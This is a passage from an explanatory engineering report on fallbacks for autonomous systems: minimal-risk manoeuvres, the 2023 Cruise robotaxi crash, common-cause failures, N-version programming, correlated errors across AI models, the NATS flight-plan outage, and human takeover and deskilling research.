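- S(σ) is the set of safe states in that mode, and the sign ∈ means "belongs to".
- M(σ) is the set of minimal-risk states, all of which lie within S(σ).
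- K is the step by which the car has reached M(σ).
- Π(σ) (capital pi) is the set of all policies that meet the condition.

A policy is fail-safe if it brings the car to a minimal-risk state in finite time, never leaves the safe states on the way, and keeps the car in a minimal-risk state from then on. A car that stops on a hill and then rolls backwards would fail the last requirement.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane 110 metres ahead when the main computer fails, and the car has no room to steer round it. S(σ) includes only positions short of the lorry. With an instant handover, braking at 3 m/s² stops the car with about six metres to spare, so this policy belongs to Π(σ). With time steps of a tenth of a second, K is 84. After a half-second delay, only 97.5 metres remain and the same policy fails, although braking at 3.3 m/s² would still work. Once even the hardest braking is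 too weak, Π(σ) is empty. Zheng and colleagues use the term "inevitable failure set" for the states from which no controller can prevent failure.

The definition places M(σ) inside S(σ), so every minimal-risk state is safe by assumption, but such a state is not always safe on a real road. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that current designs rarely connect the formal idea to the minimal risk conditions in regulations. K also has no upper limit, so a designer has to add a deadline that fits the fault.

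### Stopping in the lane, pulling over or carrying on

A car that loses part of its equipment usually has three possible responses:

| Response | What the car still needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and basic steering | A vehicle behind hits it, or it blocks the road |
| Pull over | Full steering, a view to the side and rear, and a free space | It hits something on the way |
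| Continue in degraded mode | Nearly everything, at lower speed | A second fault occurs before it arrives |

Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment, so it remains possible after the worst faults. Brettin and colleagues point out that SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, gives such a stop as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats this as different from reaching a minimal risk condition. In their view, a car that stops without analysing its surroundings is not carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the stop ends well.

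Continuing in degraded mode lets the car avoid stopping in a bad place, but a second fault has about 70 times as long to occur during a ten-minute drive to a depot as during an 8.3-second stop. Continuing is a good choice only if the car still has a working fallback for the next fault, which it does not if it is already using its last brake circuit.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly in a safe circle. Nagarajan and colleagues report that an experimental cargo drone at the German Aerospace Center ends its flight if it crosses a virtual boundary, and comes down over unpopulated land.

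### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped, then pulled over with her still underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator.

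The pedestrian entered the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The taxi was travelling at about 8 metres per second, and braking at that moment would have prevented the collision. The taxi sent its braking and steering commands 0.53 seconds later, when it was about two metres from her. Stopping in that distance would have taken roughly twice the braking force that tyres can provide.

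The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. One front wheel spun because her body was holding the car back. At 5.8 seconds the software responded to the wheel slip by entering a degraded mode, which slowed the car until it stopped at 8.8 seconds. Without the degraded mode, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

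In its recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise explained that the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software had recorded the frontal impact as a side impact. It also had the car's location wrong, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A camera on the left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person's.

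The software had calculated a path through S(σ) to a minimal-risk state at the roadside. But a person was under the car, so every state in which the car moved was outside S(σ). A mathematical guarantee would not have helped, because it would have applied to the situation the software had calculated rather than the real one.

Staying in the lane would have been the best choice. The car had stopped on a street with a 25 mph speed limit, and remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman concludes that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision, regardless of public pressure to keep traffic moving.

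Critics had attacked Cruise for cars that stood in the road, and Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. The San Francisco blackout later showed how much harm a fleet can do by waiting for remote staff. But blackouts and collisions call for different rules. Thousands of cars may meet a dark traffic signal on the same evening, whereas the Cruise collision was the first pedestrian injury involving one of the company's cars in more than five million miles. Requiring a car to stay still after it detects a collision would rarely block a road, and moving too soon can kill someone.

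Cruise adopted such a response for this kind of collision. It recalled 950 cars and told NHTSA that with the new software the car would have remained stationary. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described a later collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a child and stopped in its lane. A remote worker contacted the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb. This case was easier because the child had already walked to the kerb, but the steps followed the order that Koopman recommends.

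### Duplicated steering, brakes and power

A fallback controller can only issue commands, so it can't stop a car whose one brake circuit has failed. A car without a driver therefore needs a second way to brake and steer, and a second power supply for both. Zheng and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz duplicates braking and steering in Drive Pilot, its automated driving system, so that the car stays controllable if a part fails. The Boeing 777 has more redundancy, with three flight computers that each contain three processing channels.

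The second set can be weaker than the first if the monitor accounts for this. Suppose the backup brake circuit can slow the car at only 2 m/s². The car then needs 12.5 seconds and 156 metres to stop from 25 m/s, instead of 8.3 seconds and 104 metres. Once the main circuit fails, the car can recover from fewer states, so it should slow down at once even if nothing is in its way. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar method for steering, which plans a stop using the limited turning force that remains after the power steering fails.

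Duplicate equipment adds weight as well as cost, which gives companies a reason to leave it out. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a separate hardware monitor for drones, but the extra size, weight and power restrict the design to drones over 10 kilograms. A car's two sets of equipment must also be independent, so they cannot share a battery.

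### Missed faults, false alarms and a switch that fails

Many published methods assume that the monitor detects a fault as soon as it begins. Zheng and colleagues note that real faults are often gradual. For example, a sensor may drift out of calibration, and the monitor then reacts late or switches back and forth between modes.

Some dangers involve no fault. The technical investigation of the Cruise collision identified no hardware or software failure, according to Koopman. The car's design could not recognise a person underneath it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires a monitor to have a specification that engineers can implement correctly. "Do not fly below this height" meets that requirement, but "Do not move if somebody may be under the car" is much harder to turn into a test on sensor data, so Simplex offers far less protection against dangers of this kind.

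The monitor should not depend on the main controller's processing either. If both use the same unverified software to perceive the road, one error can give both of them wrong information. Engineers then have to verify that software to the monitor's standard, which removes much of the saving expected from the pattern.

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer faults but causes more needless stops. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, a monitor that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours causes ten needless stops a day. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the fleet has one every ten days, which means 100 needless stops for each necessary one. The company can make the monitor wait longer for confirmation, but a car moving at 25 metres per second travels another 2.5 metres for each extra tenth of a second. The better remedy is to make needless stops less harmful,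 for instance by slowing the car gently while the monitor checks again.

Finally, the handover equipment can fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller, and that its guarantee holds only if the fallback controller and the switching logic run correctly. Sha sets three requirements: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple fallback controller, the fallback controller must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. One method Sha describes is to put the fallback controller on its own chip, where an operating system crash cannot affect it.

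More elaborate arrangements, such as several computers that vote on who is in control, add new failure modes, and Zheng and colleagues find that researchers who study control methods pay these too little attention. Engineers can also design the switch on the principle of the railway track circuit, so that the fallback takes over whenever the main controller's regular signal stops arriving. A broken wire then causes a needless stop, which is usually less harmful than the fallback failing to take over.

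## What makes a backup independent of the system it replaces?

A backup is useful only if it still works after the event that stopped the main system. Engineers often estimate the chance of losing both by multiplying their separate probabilities of failure. For example, suppose two sets of equipment can each do the job alone, and each fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If their failures are independent, both will fail together once in every 100 million times. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that this calculation appeals to manufacturers and regulators because it lets them claim far higher reliability than any laboratory test could demonstrate.

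If 5% of each channel's failures have a shared cause that also disables the other channel, the pair fails about five times in a million demands, roughly 500 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers call the shared fraction β (beta). If each channel fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. With p = 0.0001 and β = 0.05, shared causes account for five joint failures in a million demands and coincidences for about nine in a billion. A third identical channel would almost eliminate the coincidences but leave the first term unchanged, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. Adding that channel would therefore reduce the total by less than 0.2%, whereas halving β would cut the total by about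 half.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading work on such failures, starting with an American reactor safety study of 1975. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta-factor model has since become the usual model because IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes it.

The standard includes checklists for estimating β by scoring a system's safeguards. Many engineers skip this step and enter 2%, according to *Typical Common Cause*, an unsigned blog post. The post contrasts that habit with *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a 2015 report by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, which derived surprisingly high values from field data. Even at 2%, the pair fails about 200 times as often as the calculation for independent channels predicts.

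Field data come from equipment that many sites have used for years. For a new pair of channels, engineers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure to be confident that the channels fail together less than once in 100 million demands. Butler and Finelli likewise argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

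A single value of β also hides large differences between causes of failure. Two identical pumps may share few mechanical breakdowns, but two computers running the same program on the same data share nearly every software error. For those errors β is close to 1, and the second computer provides almost no protection. In June 1996 both guidance computers of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, because the software they shared had produced a number too large for it to handle. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

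### What two channels can share

To reduce β, engineers have to find what the channels share and separate it. They should run the tests below on a copy of the system, or on the system itself when nobody depends on it.

| Shared item | How to separate it | How to test the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A separate supply and battery for each channel | Cut the main supply while the backup carries the full load |
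| Network | Links from two carriers on different routes, or a backup that needs no connection | Disconnect the main link, and check that the two cables do not run through one duct |
| Sensors | A second sensor that measures a different physical quantity | Give the main channel a wrong but plausible reading |
| Input data | A filter that holds back any message that has stopped the main channel | Send both channels malformed and contradictory messages |
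| Software | A simpler program with a different design, or a mechanical fallback | Run both on the same large set of inputs and count joint failures |
| Supplier | A second company with no important subcontractor in common | Block the first supplier's servers and accounts during a drill |
| Cloud region (a group of data centres in one area) | A second region, or a computer on site | Block all traffic to the first region, including logins |
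| AI model | A fallback that uses no learned model, or a model from another developer | Compare the errors of both on difficult cases from the system's own work |
| Maintenance staff | Different technicians, working on different days | Check the work records, and run one channel before anyone services the other |
| Stop command | A separate command and authorisation for the backup | Stop the main system in a drill and check that the backup keeps running |

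Some shared dependencies are easy to miss. Two suppliers may rent computers in the same cloud region, and a backup in a second region may still need a login service in the first. Remote staff are a shared resource too, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

Two channels can also fail together because they are too close to each other. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded in flight. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems with separate pumps and fluid, but shrapnel cut all three, and the crew could no longer control the plane normally.

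A backup sensor needs different weaknesses from the main one, as well as separate wiring. The flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on a single sensor, but even two sensors are not independent if they are the same type, because both can ice up together. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite positioning, a method Downer calls functional diversity. Downer adds that this never makes the instruments completely independent, because moisture or violent shaking can damage instruments of different types.

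A maintenance error can make parts with no physical link fail together. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which the same staff checked all three engines and refitted their oil lines without the rings that prevent leaks. Several engines then failed on one flight.

In a deliberate shutdown, the backup most needs to be independent of the stop command. If a hospital withdraws a faulty automatic controller by switching off every ventilator with a certain software version, it may also switch off the spares. The command should end the automatic function and leave the backup running. The backup can also turn out to be harmful, so the operating company needs a second command to stop it, which nobody can trigger by accident along with the first.

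Even a well-separated backup may not work when somebody needs it. In 1995 the US aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because a rarely used reserve part could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a standby generator fails silently once every ten years on average. If staff test it once a year, each failure goes unnoticed for an average of six months, so the generator is out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

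Experts can also disagree about whether two things are separate. Downer reports that American and European regulators applied an identically worded rule on separating duplicate wiring to the Boeing 747-400. The Europeans interpreted it more strictly, so Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the approval process, and two versions of the aircraft now exist.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

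Making software independent is harder than separating cables, because programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 100 million demands.

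*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification without discussing their versions, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

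The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so where the students studied did not explain the overlap. Some faults came from the geometry in the task. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing catches unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

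Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged in the original paper that the experiment used only one problem, that most of the programmers had little work experience, and that the longest program had about 1,000 lines. The result shows that nobody can calculate the benefit of voting by multiplying failure rates, but it does not show that voting is useless.

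Some designs use a second program only to detect errors. The Airbus A310 compares two programs that control its slats and flaps and disconnects the system if they disagree for too long, because the crew can land without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both designs need a safe response to disagreement, and neither can detect an error that both programs make in the same way.

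### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs by different agents, in different languages, failed on the same inputs. Most of them had taken the same shortcut of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

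Ron and colleagues still recommend voting. A single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times, averaged over every possible group. But more than half of the 387 comes from one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three failed 419 times. Judging by the failure counts, about 18 of the 48 programs shared the mistake responsible. In any group containing two of those programs, the two outvoted the third even when it was right.

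AI models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted.

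*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Part of the correlation arises because a surprising result makes every forecaster wrong, but that is also true of people.

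*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, and also between models that were individually more accurate. If this trend continues, better models will fail less often (a lower p in the beta-factor model), but a larger share of their failures will coincide (a higher β).

These studies did not test models that drive cars or adjust ventilators, so their figures cannot serve as β for such systems. The studies are still good evidence against treating a second AI model as an independent check on the first. A fallback that uses no learned model, such as a simple braking controller or a mechanical limit on a pump's dose, is a better choice where it can do the job.

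### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

An air traffic failure in the United Kingdom shows that two computers can be physically separate and still share a weakness. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the system that NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the country, used to extract the British part of each flight plan for its controllers. The system's main and secondary computers stood in separate rooms, each with its own power supply and data feed, but they used the same software and the same type of hardware.

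The flight plan that stopped them was for a Los Angeles to Paris flight and complied with international rules. To find where the aircraft would leave British airspace, the software looked for a waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It found a match in DVL, the code for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. In the original plan, DVL referred to Devil's Lake, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.

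The software had therefore calculated an exit from British airspace that came before the entry. It treated this as corrupt data and disconnected the main computer from the controllers' system, as its designers intended. The secondary computer took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. All automatic processing ended about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

The fallback was for staff to type in flight plans by hand. At seven terminals, they could enter about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that the computers handled in a typical busy hour. The controllers' system already held data for the next four hours, but this data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. Staff therefore concentrated on correcting the data for aircraft already in the air, and NATS reduced the number of new flights. The limit was 360 flights an hour at 11:00 and 30 by 13:00.

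Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure, but it disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people. The panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The repair took hours because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue. Whenever engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and stopped. NATS waited more than four hours before asking the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help. Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

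The two computers were independent if the power failed or a disk broke, but a bad input affected them as if they were one system. NATS and the manufacturer said the secondary computer was mainly meant to protect against hardware faults. The typing terminals kept working because they bypassed the software that had failed.

NATS told the panel that the main obstacle to using different software in the second computer was the cost of developing, integrating and approving it. NATS does use different software in its most critical systems, such as radio and radar. The panel thought the system should at least have set the faulty plan aside. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were corrupt, so stopping was the safest response.

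That justifies stopping the main computer, but it is a poor reason to give the second computer the same plan. The manufacturer agreed in hindsight that the design should have prevented this. Setting a plan aside carries some risk because later messages may amend it, but engineers could have handled one missing plan far more easily than a complete stop.

NATS estimated that its manual fallback would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to type 80% as many plans as the computers processed, and it expected them to make more errors. Over seven to nine years, the extra staff would cost as much as one outage of this size. The panel accepted that this expansion was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

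### Can more redundancy make a system less safe?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could increase the danger. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out the mechanisms Sagan proposed, which apply to machines as well as guards.

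Every added part can also fail, and some failures destroy the whole system. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8%. With four, the engines almost never all fail, but more of them can explode, so the risk rises to about 3.9%. Boeing used the same reasoning, with realistic figures, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because one of them may secretly work for the attackers.

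Complexity adds to the problem because the behavior of a system with more parts is harder to predict. According to Downer, Sagan's earlier research found that false signals from safety devices and backups in America's missile-warning system had nearly started nuclear wars.

People may also put in less effort when they believe someone else will catch a mistake, which Sagan called social shirking. If a hospital assigns two people to watch the same alarm screen, each may assume the other is watching.

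Redundancy can also make people overconfident, so that they take greater risks or stop preparing for the worst case. Before 1982, the aviation industry taught pilots to treat signs that a Boeing 747 had lost all four engines as an instrument fault, because it considered such a loss so unlikely. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the ash.

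Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the size of these effects decides the question, and that nobody had measured them. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn kept the starting value but instead reduced everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion for each added guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job:

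| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: minus 15% each | Bunn: minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers proportional reductions more plausible, since many sites employ many guards and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are worthless. More guards can also make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of defeating. A larger force might stand and fight, and it could also apply a two-person rule, so that no guard is ever alone at a critical point. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to measure how the size of a force affects its performance.

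According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary of other replies, Yellman thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, while Apostolakis doubted that an extra guard counts as redundancy at all, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Ghaffarzadegan's own simulation supported two of Sagan's mechanisms. Infiltration by insiders made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and aggravated the infiltration. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. The model is built mostly on Sagan's assumptions, so it shows that his argument is coherent but not that real guards behave this way.

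Sagan's argument is most convincing against a third or fourth backup of the same kind. In the beta-factor example, a third identical channel reduced joint failures by less than 0.2%, so even a small new hazard could outweigh the benefit. The argument is much less convincing against a first backup that has little in common with the main system. NATS's typing terminals were slow, but without them controllers would have been unable to correct the flight data they were using to keep aircraft apart.

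## Can people take over when the system stops?

When NATS lost its flight-plan computers, its staff were on duty, knew the job and had working terminals. A company that names a person as its fallback needs the same conditions to hold when its system stops. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself tends to undermine them.

### Bainbridge's argument

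Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. A designer who thinks people are slow and unreliable automates every task that can be specified in advance. The person supervising the system gets the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks mostly arise in rare, abnormal situations, and automation has removed the routine work that would have prepared the supervisor for them.

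Physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. But people usually have to take over because something has gone wrong with the plant, and handling that takes more skill than normal operation.

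People also forget knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never have that experience.

Watching the system is a poor substitute for running it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making supervisors write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct. Supervisors of a very reliable system get the least practice, so their training may need the most spending.

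Bainbridge did not measure how quickly or how much people's skills decline. If a failure could do harm within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response instead of a human fallback, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

### Four conditions for a human fallback

A person can replace an autonomous system only if four conditions hold:

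- Presence: enough people are there, or can get there, before harm begins.
- Knowledge of the current state: they know what the system was doing and what has changed.
- Skill: they can do the task by hand, under pressure and with unusual faults.
- Working manual controls: the equipment still responds to them without the system that stopped.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the fallback works only about 66% of the time. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote staff presumably had the skill to clear a car through a junction, but there were too few of them. Some driverless taxis, such as those made by the American company Zoox, have no steering wheel or pedals, so even a skilled driver standing next to one cannot drive it away.

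In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots were in the cockpit and their controls worked, but they apparently never understood that the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

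### How quickly drivers take back control

Some cars drive themselves in certain conditions and ask the person in the driver's seat to take over when they reach a limit. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, of how long this takes. Take-over time ran from the request, or from the event that made it necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

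The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation of these averages was 1.45 seconds, but individual drivers vary more than that. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the slow drivers are the ones who crash.

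In one experiment listed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for reaction times and has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 12 needed more than 7 seconds and about one in 80 needed more than 10.

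Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers holding a device such as a phone took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were about 1.4 seconds faster with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual request, although few studies had tested this. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Nearly all of the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

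Drivers can respond to a takeover request before they understand the traffic around them. A driver who brakes after two seconds, for example, may not yet have seen the car in the next lane. Researchers therefore also study the time budget, the time between the request and the moment the automation reaches its limit. The experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate led to recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In those experiments, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended budgets left them another 6 seconds to understand the situation and act. Researchers often use a budget of seven seconds, but at least two of the studies reviewed suggest that this is too short for many drivers. If the budget is very long, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm.

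These times are short enough if the car can detect its limit in advance. At 25 metres per second, a car covers 250 metres in 10 seconds, so it has to detect the end of a motorway section or a closed lane at least that far ahead. The times are far too long if the steering computer fails without warning. At that speed, a car pointing two degrees off its lane's direction drifts sideways at about 0.9 metres per second, so an average-sized car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line in about one second. The driver can be the fallback for a foreseeable limit, but a sudden failure requires a fallback controller that is already running.

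In a factory or control room, learning the current state of the process can take much longer than reaching the controls. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A technician at a water company has that much time if several hours of treated water are in store. A patient whose ventilator has stopped can't wait that long. A hand-operated bag is a useful fallback partly because a nurse can start squeezing it before anybody knows what went wrong.

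### The Polish colonoscopy study

Medicine provides some of the most direct evidence on whether people lose skill when they work with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

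*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

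| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention when it was off.

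But nobody randomly assigned doctors to AI exposure, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment missed. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

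Earlier randomised trials found that AI software raises adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with it (25.3%) than they had without it a few months before (28.4%). They may have become less attentive even with the software's help, or the patients may have been different. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it makes it harder to believe that the doctors simply lost skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

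### Later studies found no such decline

In a Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more across 5,013 examinations. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

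This does not rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points. AI had not helped them find more polyps, so they may have relied on it too little to lose anything.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference may instead arise because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them. A decline may appear while doctors use the software and disappear once it is gone. That would be reassuring for a permanent withdrawal, but a sudden shutdown affects people who relied on the system the day before. The Norwegian averages cover about 100 or more examinations for most of the doctors, so they could easily hide a bad first week.

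A Japanese study makes the Polish result look less general. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study involved 53 doctors and did not assign patients at random. The doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

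A modest loss of skill can be worth accepting. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a randomised comparison of American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. If AI raises detection by 4.2 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, overall detection falls only if AI is unavailable in more than 41% of examinations. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, still considers the loss of skill an open question.

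An average like this is a reasonable guide for colonoscopy, because the patient can usually have another examination, but it would be a poor guide for a ventilator or an aircraft, where one failed takeover can be fatal.

### What pilots lose when they stop flying by hand

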